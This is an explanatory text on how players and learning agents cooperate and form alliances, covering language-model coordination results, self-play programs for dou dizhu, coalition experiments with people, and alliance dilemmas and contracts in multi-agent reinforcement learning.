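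The models did best in games where players gain by making the same choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored perfectly in five of the seven scored game types. Two small models that anyone can download, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in games where both players do best by cooperating. The number of actions made little difference.

Many of the small models failed when the players had to choose differently. Several scored below −0.5 in a game that rewards only different actions, and Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the restaurant type of game. In a two-action game, two copies with identical instructions that each choose the first action with probability p will choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2.

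Yet GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 where the players had to choose different options, so something must have distinguished its copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe querying them "as Players 1 and 2". If the prompts included those numbers, a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would explain the result.

It is also unclear how much the models used the fact that their partner was a copy, because the study reports no comparison with games in which they lacked this information. A model that cooperates out of habit would score as high in a prisoner's dilemma as one that reasons like Hofstadter.

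The team games had two teams of two or three copies each, and payoffs depended on how many members of each team chose each action. When both teams needed a target number of members to choose an action, every model scored above 0 with two actions, from 0.06 to 0.59. With three actions, those scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.24, and most scores in the other types of game were negative. In games where the teams had to make similar choices, even Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two strongest models in the team games, fell from 0.13 with two actions to −0.12 with three. The researchers suggest that a third action makes it harder to guess how teammates will split. A team of three can split in four ways over two actions and in ten ways over three.

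These results cover only the eleven small models. The two frontier models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not play the team games because of the cost. The benchmark also did not include a two-against-one game. It included two-player matching pennies, but only as an unscored control.

The scoring method would not suit a two-against-one game in any case, because it adds up everyone's payoffs, and that total never changes in a zero-sum game. A suitable test would measure the team's own payoff and use another copy of the model as the lone player, which could try to predict what the teammates will show from what it would show in their place.

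## How agents learn teamwork through self-play

Two agents that train together as the peasants can adapt to each other over millions of games, unlike partners who have never played together. But no one shows them which plays help a partner, and in the simplest kind of training their only feedback is whether their side won.

### Why a shared reward can teach a player to pass

Suppose a peasant can either beat its partner's last play or pass. If it passes, its partner goes out first in 80% of games, the peasant itself in 10% and the landlord in 10%. If it beats the play, it goes out first in 50% of games, its partner in 10% and the landlord in 40%. The table compares two ways of rewarding the peasant, each giving +1 for success and −1 for failure.

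| Choice | Average reward if only its own finish counts | Average reward if either peasant's finish counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Beat the partner's play | 0 | +0.2 |

An agent rewarded only for its own finish will learn to get in its partner's way, but with the joint reward it will learn from the same experience to pass.

DouZero, the 2021 program from the first section, learns such averages directly. Most situations never come up twice, so its neural network has to generalise. Zha and colleagues therefore encoded each play as a grid of card counts. If attaching a 3 to three kings works well, the network can also raise its estimate for attaching a 3 to three jacks.

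DouZero trained for 30 days on one server with four graphics processors. Within ten days it had overtaken DeltaDou, an earlier program that played about as well as top humans. For the first five days, DouZero's choices became more similar to those of human experts. After that, they became less similar while its results kept improving, so it was probably finding strategies the experts did not use.

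Some of its recorded plays look like teamwork. In one game, a peasant has the lead and its partner has one card left. The network's estimate is 0.971 for leading a 3 and 0.808 for leading a 4, which correspond to winning chances of about 99% and 90%. The partner's card is no higher than a 4, so it can't beat a 4.

In another game, a peasant passes so that its partner can finish. The partner leads a pair of 6s and has only a pair of queens left. The landlord, who holds a queen and a king, passes. The first peasant could play a pair of 7s, 9s or kings, but passes too. The partner then plays the queens and wins the game for both.

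The log shows that the peasant gave up nothing by passing and did not need to pass. The landlord had no pair, so if the peasant had played its 7s, the partner could still have gone out with the queens. Zha and colleagues nonetheless present the pass as a sign that DouZero has learned not to fight its teammate.

The play just before this looked less cooperative but mattered more. The peasant that later passed had led a queen, and its partner beat the queen with a king. If the partner had passed, the landlord could have played their king, which nobody could beat, and then gone out with their queen.

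An agent's decision to pass or to beat its partner's card does not by itself show whether it is cooperating. One way to investigate a play is to change something public about the partner, such as how many cards it has left, and check whether the agent's choice changes. This would show what the choice depends on, but not whether the agent intends to help. DouZero's network estimates a reward for each play, and that reward does not distinguish between an agent helping its partner and helping itself.

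Zha and colleagues found that the peasants pulled further ahead of the landlord as training went on, and that DouZero's advantage over other programs tended to be larger when it played the peasants. They suggest that its peasants had learned to cooperate. But the peasants' share of wins does not measure teamwork, as the researchers' results for games with the same program in all three seats show.

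| Program in every seat | Games won by the peasants |
|---|---|
| DouZero | 58% |
| DeltaDou | 59% |
| Network trained to copy human experts | 59% |
| RHCP, a rule-based program | 50% |
| Random legal plays | 65% |

Peasants who play at random win more often than any of the others, probably because each starts with fewer cards than the landlord and only one of them has to play all their cards.

Changing one side while keeping the same opponent is more informative. Against DeltaDou as landlord, DouZero's peasants won 68% of games, while DeltaDou's own peasants won 59%. Against DeltaDou's peasants, DouZero won 49% as landlord and DeltaDou won 41%. DouZero was therefore better in both roles, with only a slightly larger advantage as the peasants.

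### Whose play earned the win

A peasant's result also depends on its partner's mistakes and cards, so a peasant can lose despite playing perfectly or win despite playing badly, for example when its partner holds both jokers. The *credit assignment problem* is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a result.

DouZero averages the rewards from many games. A good play gets a reward of −1 whenever the team loses, but over enough games its average should still be higher than a bad play's. If one play wins 55% of the time and another wins 50%, their average rewards differ by only 0.1, while the reward in each game is either +1 or −1, so a program would need about 800 games with each play to be reasonably sure which was better.

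Games in which one side's cards are much stronger are also less useful for training, because the players' choices hardly affect the result. *DouZero+* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added a "coach" network that estimates the landlord's chance of winning from the three starting hands, and skipped deals in which that chance was too high or too low. It also trained a network to predict the next player's cards, which are the partner's cards when the peasant who plays straight after the landlord makes the prediction.

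Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PerfectDou*, reduced the effect of luck by showing part of the program everybody's cards during training. A *policy network* chooses plays using only what a real player would know. A separate *value network* receives all three hands and estimates the reward that the player can expect. Training then adjusts the policy according to the *advantage* of each play,

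$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward after the play and V(s) is the expected reward before it.

If the peasants' cards are good enough to win 90% of the time, their expected reward is 0.8, so a win is only 0.2 better than expected. If their cards win just 30% of the time, the expected reward is −0.4 and a win is 1.4 better than expected. A value network that received only one peasant's cards could not distinguish these cases when they differed only in the partner's hand, so it would sometimes credit the peasant for its partner's good cards.

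After training, the program no longer needs the value network, so it can play without access to hidden cards. But the policy network has to make the same choice in all situations that look the same to the player. For example, leading a low card might raise the expected reward by 0.6 if the partner holds one hand and lower it by 0.3 if the partner holds another. If the first hand is twice as likely, the average effect is +0.3, and training makes the low lead more likely whichever hand the partner holds.

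Yang and colleagues also gave the agents feedback before the end of the game. For each player, their program calculated N, the smallest number of plays needed to get rid of all the player's cards. The peasants' lead over the landlord is then

$$N_{\text{landlord}}-\min(N_{\text{peasant 1}},\,N_{\text{peasant 2}}).$$

Both peasants receive a reward when their lead over the landlord grows and a penalty when it shrinks, and the landlord's reward is the negative of their combined reward. Suppose the landlord needs five more plays and the peasants need three and seven. The peasants lead by two, because only the peasant closer to finishing counts. If that peasant goes from three to two, both peasants receive the same reward. If the other goes from seven to six, neither receives anything. The peasant who is further behind can therefore break up its own hand to stop the landlord without reducing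 the reward.

PerfectDou's extra reward encourages the weaker peasant to support the stronger one, so the program did not have to learn that kind of teamwork from wins and losses alone. It became stronger than DouZero with about a tenth as many training samples. But the two programs differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra reward contributed.

Later work suggests that it is not essential. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) trained an agent that beat PerfectDou with the same amount of training and a reward only at the end of the game. They did this by removing noise from another source, the random choices players make later in the game.

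Fan and Farina give the example of a version of matching pennies in which the first player wins 1 for a match and loses 1 otherwise. If the second player shows heads half the time, both of the first player's options are worth 0 on average. But each game ends in +1 or −1, and the standard training method credits that result to the first player's choice, even if the value network is perfectly accurate. Fan and Farina instead use the average result over the second player's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. The training program can calculate this because it has access to every player's policy.

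For a peasant, this means a good play no longer looks bad just because the partner chose at random between two options and picked the worse one.

### Learning while the partner changes

The peasants also have to learn while the other players' behaviour keeps changing. PerfectDou has a separate model for each seat, and each learns from its own plays while the other two are also learning. A tactic that helps the current version of the partner may not help the next version.

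Two players who only want to show the same side of a coin can have this problem. Suppose one shows heads and the other tails. Each could match by switching if the other stayed the same, so both switch, and they still don't match. If they always respond this way, they will never match.

Smaller changes solve the problem in this game. If each player shifts its probabilities a little at a time, both move towards flipping a fair coin. Any slight imbalance then grows until they end up on the same side, because a player whose partner leans towards heads does better by leaning towards heads too.

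Adding a lone player makes the situation less stable. Once the teammates lean towards heads, the lone player learns to show tails, which gives the teammates a reason to move to tails, and so on. Sokota and colleagues dealt with such cycles in Ataraxos, the program they built for dou dizhu and several other games. They limited how far the policy could move in each update and added a reward for keeping its choices random. Early in training, they allowed large updates but strongly rewarded randomness. They then reduced the update size and the reward for randomness together, so that the policy could settle without swinging.

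In the board game Stratego, Sokota and colleagues found that too quickly reducing the program's encouragement to play randomly brought fast early progress but left it with too little randomness. It then had trouble learning more and was often easy to exploit.

Yang and colleagues note that self-play is guaranteed in theory to converge to a Nash equilibrium in some two-player settings, but not in three-player games. Even if training converges, a team can be stuck in a bad equilibrium like the one in the coin game, where it would gain only if both members switched together.

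### Searching during play

DouZero and PerfectDou do all their learning before the game starts. Ataraxos also runs simulations before each play, using a *belief network* that estimates who holds the hidden cards. Sokota and colleagues trained this network on self-play games in which the true hands were available, so it can learn which hands usually lead to a particular series of plays and passes. The section on signals used Bayes' rule to make the same kind of inference.

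The search works as follows.

1. Ataraxos lists the options for its next decision. It builds a complicated play in stages, such as choosing three kings first and the attached card afterwards.
2. It uses the belief network to generate possible hands for the other two players. With ten options, it generates 20 deals for each option.
3. It tries the option in each of these deals and simulates the rest of the game, with the policy network choosing every player's moves.
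4. It averages the results and makes the options that did well more likely than they were under the original policy.

When Ataraxos plays both peasants, each runs its own search without seeing the other's cards. If search changed one peasant's behaviour too much, its partner might misread its plays, because the partner's belief network learned from games without search. Limiting the change in the last step should help prevent this.

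Results from Hanabi suggest that partners can both search without confusing each other. In the two-player game, Ataraxos averaged 24.45 points without search, 24.61 when one player searched and 24.65 when both did. In the five-player game, the average rose from 23.49 to 24.41 when everyone searched.

### Tracking each rank separately

In November 2026, Fan and Farina beat Ataraxos with a program that doesn't search. Their improvement, the *Field-Time Transformer*, changes how the network processes the game's history.

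The Field-Time Transformer keeps a separate record for each of the 13 ranks and the two jokers, whereas many earlier networks compress the whole history into one list of numbers. The record for sevens, for example, includes how many the player holds and how many each of the three players has played. Another record covers general information such as whose turn it is, the combination to beat and how many cards everyone has left.

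The network then alternates between two steps. One combines information about different ranks at the same moment, which can help the network recognise a run or identify which high cards are still missing. The other processes the history of each rank. Both use *attention*, a method for learning how much weight to give each piece of information.

Fan and Farina trained the program with the noise-reducing method described above. It passed Ataraxos after 6,000 of its 40,000 training rounds. They trained it for dou dizhu only once, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between runs.

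### Margins in points per deal

In the standard comparison, two programs play every deal twice, swapping roles for the second game. The landlord wins or loses 2 points, and each bomb doubles the amount. A program's margin on a deal is half the difference between its landlord score and its rival's landlord score. Without bombs, the margin is 0 if the landlord wins both games, and a program that wins in both roles has a margin of 2.

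Luck decides many deals, so even a margin of 0.2 points per deal matters. Without bombs, that margin would correspond to winning 55% of games. The table gives each program's average margin over its opponents, with standard errors of at most 0.016.

| Program | Against Ataraxos | Against Ataraxos without search | Against PerfectDou | Against DouZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field-Time Transformer | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.366 | 0.548 |
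| Ataraxos | – | 0.107 | 0.199 | 0.350 |
| Ataraxos without search | −0.107 | – | 0.152 | 0.286 |
| PerfectDou | −0.199 | −0.152 | – | 0.142 |

Search improved Ataraxos by 0.107 points against its own policy, but only by about 0.04 to 0.06 against the other three programs. One likely reason is that every player in its simulations plays like Ataraxos, so the simulations are less accurate when the real opponent plays differently.

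Sokota and colleagues also report that with Ataraxos in every seat, the peasants together win an average of 0.696 points per deal. This is partly because the test has no bidding. In a normal game, players bid to be landlord when they have good cards, but here the landlord gets a random hand plus the three extra cards. *AlphaDou* criticises earlier programs for leaving out the bidding or bidding at random.

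The next table shows how much each improvement helped the peasants and how much it helped the landlord. In each comparison, one side uses the newer version and the other uses the older one.

| Improvement | Gain for the peasants | Gain for the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| From DouZero to PerfectDou | 0.203 | 0.080 |
| From PerfectDou to Ataraxos without search | 0.210 | 0.094 |
| Adding search to Ataraxos | 0.120 | 0.095 |

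The peasants gained a lot from search, but the landlord gained almost as much. Each figure in the last row has a standard error of about 0.037, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Sokota and colleagues describe the gain as particularly large for the peasants and suggest that search improves the peasants' coordination.

The first two rows show a much clearer difference, with the peasants gaining more than twice as much as the landlord. Better teamwork might explain this, but upgrading the peasants also replaces two players instead of one, so their gain might be twice as large even if each just played its own cards better.

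Researchers could separate these explanations by upgrading one peasant at a time. If upgrading both helped more than the sum of the separate upgrades, the extra gain would come from how well the new peasants worked together. Some of that gain might still reflect habits the new peasants share only with each other, since a new peasant and an old one could misunderstand each other as the Hanabi agents from separate training runs did.

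A team can also beat every other program and still have weaknesses, just as teammates who always show heads in the three-coin game can do well until the lone player notices.

The usual measure of such weaknesses is *exploitability*, which Fan and Farina define as the average amount a player could gain by switching to a best response while the other players keep their strategies. In smaller games, where they could calculate it exactly, their training method lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with established methods. Zha and colleagues write that dou dizhu is far too large for this calculation.

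Low exploitability does not show good teamwork either, because exploitability is zero even in a Nash equilibrium that is bad for the team. A more useful measure is the payoff the team can guarantee against a landlord who plays a best response.

Researchers could get a partial answer by freezing the two peasants and training a new landlord only to beat them. If it did much better than the landlords in the table, it would have found a weakness. If it didn't, the peasants might be hard to exploit, or the new landlord might not have learned enough.

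### Language models that copy strong players

An agent can also learn teamwork by copying another player's moves. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, a 2025 study of eight card games including dou dizhu, fine-tuned already trained language models (trained them further) on games played by strong programs. The fine-tuned models could approach the strength of the programs they learned from. Training on several games at once helped when the rules were similar but could hurt when they differed. The models also lost some of their general abilities, although mixing ordinary instructions into the training reduced the loss.

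The stronger program has already learned which plays help a partner, so a model trained this way can learn when to pass just by predicting what that program would do. But how well it plays depends on the quality of the examples. Zha and colleagues trained a network with the same design as DouZero's to copy expert human players, and it won only 34% of its games against DouZero.

### Joining a wrestling match

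In TripleSumo, a simulated wrestling contest that Wang, Das and Millard introduced in 2022, a robot called Bug joins two others, Ant and Spider, that are already fighting. Bug has to learn to help Ant push Spider out of the ring. It receives frequent rewards during the match as well as one for the final result, so it does not have to learn from wins and losses alone.

Dou dizhu peasants help each other by choosing which cards to play and when to pass, often without knowing what the partner needs. Bug helps Spider by moving and pushing, which affects Spider immediately. Bug also joins a match between two existing wrestlers. If their behaviour stays the same while Bug learns, Bug doesn't have to adapt to a constantly changing partner.

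Wang and colleagues judged Bug's cooperation by how often and how quickly the pair won. These measures show whether Bug is useful, but not whether it coordinates with Ant. A robot that ignored Ant and charged at Spider would also make Spider easier to push out, much as the two bakers in the first section hurt the third without working together. A stricter test would compare Bug with a robot that had trained one-on-one against Spider. If Bug helped Ant more than that robot did, it would probably have learned something about working with a partner as well as how to push.

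## Forming an alliance when no team is fixed

In the wrestling match, the designers decided that Bug would help Ant. When no team is fixed, players have to choose a partner, agree on how to share what they win, and then decide whether to keep the agreement.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied the simplest game of this kind, the three-player majority game, in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Each of the three players names one of the others. If two players name each other, they take 1 unit from the third and divide it as they have agreed. Otherwise nobody pays anything.

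### Why every division can be upset

Suppose the players look for a division that no pair would want to leave. Let a, b and c be their net gains, which always add up to zero. A and B can take 1 from C by naming each other, so they will be content only if a + b is at least 1. The same goes for the other pairs:

$$a+b\ge 1,\qquad a+c\ge 1,\qquad b+c\ge 1.$$

Each player appears in two of these conditions, so adding them gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3. The gains would have to total at least 3/2, but they total 0, so at least one pair can do better under any division. The same is true if the players divide a prize of 1 by majority vote, because 1 is also less than 3/2.

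The *core* of a game is the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on by acting alone. The core of the majority game is empty. For example, if A and B split their unit equally, C can offer A 3/4 to switch sides. C then gains 1/4 instead of losing 1. But B now loses 1, and can offer C 1/2 to switch sides, which leads to another equal split with A as the loser.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution is the set of three equal splits, between A and B, A and C, and B and C. No two players both gain by switching from one of these to another. If A leaves B for C, C gains but A still gets 1/2. Any other division leaves at least two players with less than 1/2 each, who would both gain by allying and splitting equally. If two players had 1/2 or more, the third would lose at least 1. Nobody can lose more than 1, so the division would be one of the equal splits. A player who thinks ahead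 may refuse an offer of 3/4, since the new partner could soon get a better offer from the player left out.

The theory therefore predicts that two players will ally and split the gain equally, but not which two. Something outside the payoffs may decide that. *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* reports an experiment in which people first joined groups based on their taste in paintings, then divided money by majority vote in threes. When two of the three came from the same group, those two allied more often than the other pairs. Shared group membership can apparently act as a focal point in Schelling's sense.

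### Why the strongest player is often left out

Real players are rarely as alike as A, B and C. The sociologist Theodore Caplow argued that the strongest of three people will try to dominate the others, so the two weaker ones will unite if together they are strong enough to control the strongest.

W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested this in 1957 with a simple board game. *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions* (Vinacke and Gullickson, 1963) describes the rules. Three players draw weights of, say, 4, 3 and 2. The experimenter rolls a die, and each player moves forward by the number on the die times their weight. If nobody allies, the player with weight 4 always wins. Two players may combine their weights if they first agree how to divide the 100-point prize, and they cannot break the alliance during that game. Any pair can beat the remaining player, since even 3 + 2 is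 more than 4.

The results supported Caplow. *Relative Conflict* (Cole, 1970) tabulates the 88 alliances between players of unequal strength in the 1957 experiment. Of these, 59 joined the two weaker players, 20 joined the strongest and the weakest, and 9 joined the two strongest.

Vinacke and Gullickson found the same preference among teenagers, but not reliably among seven- and eight-year-olds. The children often formed a three-way alliance or none at all, and when two of them allied, they usually split the prize equally. They may not have understood the weights, but ignoring the weights is also reasonable when any pair can win.

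Some of the weak players' alliances may have had little to do with winning. In another version, the weights were 3, 1 and 1, so the two weak players could not win even together. In 15 of 18 groups, teenagers in the weak positions still allied with each other more often than chance would predict. Vinacke and Gullickson could not tell whether the teenagers had misunderstood the weights or wanted to show solidarity.

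The board game also lets the strongest player win if nobody allies, an advantage that the others might resent. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) removed this advantage. Its participants played landowners with 4, 3 and 2 acres. A developer offered €100,000 for at least 5 acres, so any two owners could sell together but none could sell alone. Each participant sent an offer to one of the others, and then all three saw the offers and chose one that included them. If two people chose the same offer, they made the sale. Otherwise, all three tried again. Participants received a small real payment in proportion to their share.

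| Owners who sold | Students in a laboratory | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 acres and 2 acres | 35 (67%) | 52 (65%) |
| 4 acres and 2 acres | 15 (29%) | 22 (28%) |
| 4 acres and 3 acres | 2 (4%) | 6 (8%) |

The extra acres brought no extra money, so game theory gives no reason to prefer one pair over another. Wissink and colleagues attribute the pattern to a belief that people should be paid in proportion to what they contribute. By that rule, the 2-acre owner would get €40,000 in a sale with the 3-acre owner but only about €33,000 with the 4-acre owner. The 3-acre owner would get €60,000 with the 2-acre owner but only about €43,000 with the 4-acre owner.

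The opening offers fit this explanation, though on average they were closer to an equal split than strictly proportional offers would be. In the laboratory, 3-acre owners offered the 2-acre owner an average of €41,790, and 4-acre owners offered an average of €38,900. Claim size also affected who got the deal. Across both experiments, the 4-acre owner joined the sale in 20 of the 32 groups where their opening claim was smaller than the 3-acre owner's, but in only 17 of the 72 where it was larger.

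Even when the two opened with equal claims, the 4-acre owner was part of only 8 of 28 sales. So the others also seem to have expected a strong partner to ask for more. About nine in ten of the 2-acre owners sent their first offer to the 3-acre owner, before seeing what anyone else would ask for.

Cole had tested the importance of the split more directly by fixing it in the rules. When allies had to divide the prize in proportion to their strength, 107 of 113 alliances joined the two weaker players. When they had to divide it equally, the figure fell to 75 of 145. That is still more than the third expected by chance, so the split does not fully explain why the weaker players joined together. Cole suggests that some players may have looked for a partner whose number was close to their own, so that a player with 6 points seemed a natural partner for one with 7 or 5.

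Players do not always prefer weak partners. Kline reviewed earlier research and found that in some studies all three pairs formed equally often and split the prize equally. *Strength-is-Weakness* reports that, in experiments with 915 groups of three, the strongest player was left out more often when players had received their resources by chance than when they had earned them.

A strong partner may also demand a larger share after joining. *Too Big to Prevail* (2021) studies alliances that settle the final split only after they form, which gives members a chance to demand more than they first accepted. Other players then have less reason to trust a promise of a generous share from someone who can later go back on it. The paper's experiment found that strength could become a disadvantage in this setting.

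### When partners have to trust each other

Cole's experiment shows how much alliances depend on whether promises are binding. The game was a *truel*, a three-player duel in which players attack one another until time runs out or at most one survives. The strongest player can do badly in such a game even if the other two form no alliance. If each player attacks their most dangerous opponent, both weaker players attack the strongest, much as the two bakers in the first section hurt the third without a pact.

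In one version, players could form binding alliances, which prevented allies from attacking each other for the rest of the game. In another, allies had to trust each other not to attack. With starting strengths of 8, 6 and 4 points, players formed 58 binding alliances but only 17 that required trust. With 9, 6 and 3 points, they formed 59 binding alliances and 7 that required trust.

Refusing to ally can make sense even when both partners would gain, because each may want to betray the other or fear being betrayed. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem precisely.

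They start with a game between two players who can each cooperate or defect. Let R be what each gets if both cooperate, and P what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a *social dilemma* if

$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad\text{and either } T>R \text{ or } P>S.$$

The first two conditions mean that a cooperator prefers a partner who also cooperates, and both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If T > R, a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner, which Hughes and colleagues call greed. If P > S, a player who expects betrayal does better by defecting too, which they call fear. The dilemma is *strict* if 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

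An *alliance dilemma* is a social dilemma between two players that arises when the third player's strategy is fixed. Hughes and colleagues call a third player who sticks to one strategy "stubborn". Such a player may do well simply because the other two cannot trust each other.

To find out how common these dilemmas are, the researchers generated 1,000 games in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, each gets 1/3. A player who alone shows tails gets p, and one who alone shows heads gets q, with p and q drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each game. The other two share the remainder, so the payoffs always total 1. Subtracting 1/3 from every payoff would make these games zero-sum without changing anyone's choices. For each game, the researchers tried 11 strategies for the stubborn player, from always heads to always tails. They found an alliance dilemma in 54% of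 the games and a strict one in 12%.

These figures follow from the payoffs. A dilemma appears when p and q are both above 1/3, so that being the odd one out always beats an equal share, or when both are below 1/3, so that it is always worse. The chance that both are above 1/3 is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and the chance that both are below is 1/9, for a total of 5/9, or about 56%. Only the dilemmas with both below 1/3 are strict, so about 11% of these games have a strict dilemma. These shares apply to one simple family of games, so we cannot infer from them how often alliance dilemmas arise in richer ones.

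### Odd One Out and Matching

The two extreme cases are simple. In *Odd One Out*, p and q are both 1, so a player whose coin differs from the other two takes everything. In *Matching*, p and q are both 0, so the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. If the stubborn player always shows heads, the other two players get the payoffs in the table.

| Their coins | Odd One Out | Matching |
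|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| One heads, one tails | heads 0, tails 1 | heads 1/2, tails 0 |
| Both tails | 0 each | 1/2 each |

In Odd One Out, when a stubborn third player sticks to heads, the other two cooperate by also showing heads, and each gets 1/3. The dilemma is one of greed, since either could get 1 by switching to tails alone. If both switch, the stubborn player becomes the odd one out and takes everything.

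If the partner shows heads with probability y, showing tails earns y on average and showing heads earns y/3, so tails is better whenever y is above zero. Hughes and colleagues calculated what happens when both players gradually shift towards the action that earns more. Both move towards always showing tails, which earns them nothing. The path depends heavily on where they start. As one player approaches always showing tails, the other gains less by switching to tails, so a player who lags behind can keep showing heads for a long time.

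The two could do much better. If each showed heads three-quarters of the time, they would average 3/8 each. If they used a shared random draw to decide which of them shows tails, they would average 1/2 each and leave the stubborn player with nothing. The dilemma is not strict because taking turns beats always cooperating.

In Matching, cooperating means showing tails together, which earns 1/2 each. Neither player can gain by betraying a partner who shows tails, because heads would also earn 1/2. But a player who shows tails alone gets nothing, while heads always earns at least 1/3, so heads has the higher average payoff unless the player is certain that the partner will show tails. This makes Matching a dilemma of fear. Hughes and colleagues found that learners who began with less than full cooperation ended up showing heads, earning 1/3 each.

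Sharing a reward would remove this trap for many starting points. If each player received the sum of both payoffs, as members of a fixed team do, tails would be the better choice whenever the partner showed tails more than a quarter of the time. The players would then draw each other towards the best result instead of away from it.

### Gifting

Trust has no time to develop in a game with coins, so Hughes and colleagues also designed *Gifting*, which is played in turns. Each of three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. The game ends after 15 turns, when no player has any chips of their own colour left. The player with the most chips wins a reward of 1, and players who tie for first place share it.

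If everyone throws away every chip, all three finish with none and get 1/3 each. If two players exchange chips while the third gets none, they tie for first and get 1/2 each. But one of them has to give first and risks getting nothing back. Suppose A gives B one chip. If B gives one back and everyone throws away the rest, A and B share the win. If B gives nothing back, B wins alone.

| What A and B do | A's payoff | B's payoff |
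|---|---|---|
| Neither gives | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each gives one chip to the other | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only A gives | 0 | 1 |

The game involves both greed, since B would rather keep the chip and win alone, and fear, since A would rather give nothing than be cheated. If every player always throws chips away, no single player can gain at any point in the game by doing something else.

Three agents that learned independently reached this equilibrium. They gave some chips early in training, when they were still acting almost at random, but soon stopped. A gift helped a rival without making the rival more likely to give a chip in return. Hughes and colleagues repeated the training from ten different starting points and reported that gifts fell to zero, leaving a three-way draw.

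They then replaced one of the learners with a simple program that copied the first learner's moves. Whenever the learner gave it a chip, the program gave one back. The learner began to give chips, and the two shared the win.

Both experiments used the same learning method, but giving a chip had a different effect in each. With an independent learner as a partner, a gift usually made the giver lose the game. With the copying program, a gift reliably led to one in return. The learner could discover this by trial and error without any idea of trust. But the researchers had built the reciprocity into the copying program, and their learners did not develop it on their own.

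### Contracts between learning agents

People often use contracts to solve problems of trust, and Hughes and colleagues let their agents make binding ones. At each step, every agent could propose a deal by naming a partner, an action for that partner and an action for itself. If two agents proposed the same deal, the game's software prevented them from taking any other action.

The agents still had to learn which contracts to propose, without being told that exchanging chips was a good idea. Each had one network output for choosing moves and another for choosing contracts, and both were trained on the game's rewards.

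When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two learned to exchange chips. They consistently tied for first place and left the third with nothing. The contract removed both parts of the dilemma, because neither agent could keep a gift without returning one, and neither had to fear that the other would do so.

When all three agents could sign contracts, they exchanged more chips and threw fewer away, but their rewards during training became more erratic. Each agent competed to be in the pair that signed. This resembles the majority game, in which any two players can profit at the third's expense. Contracts let an agent rely on its partner but do not determine which two agents become partners. In 50 games after training, agents that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

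Software that blocks every forbidden move is a strong form of enforcement. People can break most human contracts, though they may be penalized for it. Hughes and colleagues therefore tried a second system, in which an agent had six time steps after signing to carry out its promise and lost 1 point of reward if it failed. The most an agent can win in Gifting is also 1, so an agent could never gain more by breaking a promise than it lost to the penalty.

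A penalty large enough to deter cheating can also deter agents from signing. At the start of training, agents act almost at random, so they often break their contracts by accident. They can avoid the penalty by keeping their promises or by never signing, and never signing is much easier to learn. They would therefore learn to refuse all contracts before they learned to play well.

The researchers dealt with this by sometimes pushing agents into contracts during training. When two agents were free to sign, the software picked a random contract and made each of them propose it with probability at least one half. The agents therefore kept experiencing contracts as their play improved, and could learn that signing was safe if they kept their promises.

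At first, the agents learned to throw chips away and even signed contracts promising to do so. Later they discovered contracts for exchanging chips, and pairs began to share the win at the third agent's expense. The agents gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because they still broke some promises.

In both systems, the rules of the game enforced cooperation. Hughes and colleagues leave open how a system of contracts could arise and last if nobody imposed it. The copying program suggests one possibility, since its own moves made cooperation worthwhile, but this worked only because it was not playing to win.

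### Partners with unequal payoffs

Countries may work together against climate change while disagreeing about who should pay. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* studies games in which the rules fix who is on the team, but the members will follow a joint plan only if it suits each of them.

The paper's main example is based on the game of chicken. Two partners each decide whether to insist or give way. Their opponent has one action that is always best, so only the partners' choices matter.

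| Partners' choices | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| One insists | 7 to the one who insists, 2 to the other | 9 |
| Both insist | 0 and 0 | 0 |

If we treat the partners as a single player and add up their payoffs, both should give way. But each could then get 7 instead of 6 by insisting. If both insist, they get nothing.

A *co-opetition equilibrium* avoids such unstable plans. A mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each partner only their own part. The equilibrium has to satisfy two conditions. The opponent's strategy must be a best response to the mediator's probabilities, and neither partner may gain by disobeying. For the first partner, write μ(a, b) for the probability of actions a and b, z for the opponent's strategy, and u₁ for the partner's own payoff. The second condition is then

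$$\sum_b \mu(a,b)\,\big[u_1(a,b,z)-u_1(a',b,z)\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

for every recommended action a and every alternative a′. The other partner has a matching condition.

In the example, suppose that half the time the mediator tells both partners to give way, and otherwise tells one of them, chosen by a fair coin, to insist and the other to give way. A partner who hears "insist" knows that the other will give way, so has no reason to disobey. A partner who hears "give way" can work out that the other will also give way with probability 2/3. Obeying then earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and insisting earns the same, 7 × 2/3 = 14/3. Neither partner gains by disobeying, and their combined payoff averages 10.5.

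If the mediator told both to give way any more often, a partner who heard "give way" would be too confident that the other had heard the same, and would insist. No co-opetition equilibrium therefore gives this team more than 10.5. In a Nash equilibrium, where the partners randomise separately, the team gets at most 84/9, or about 9.3.

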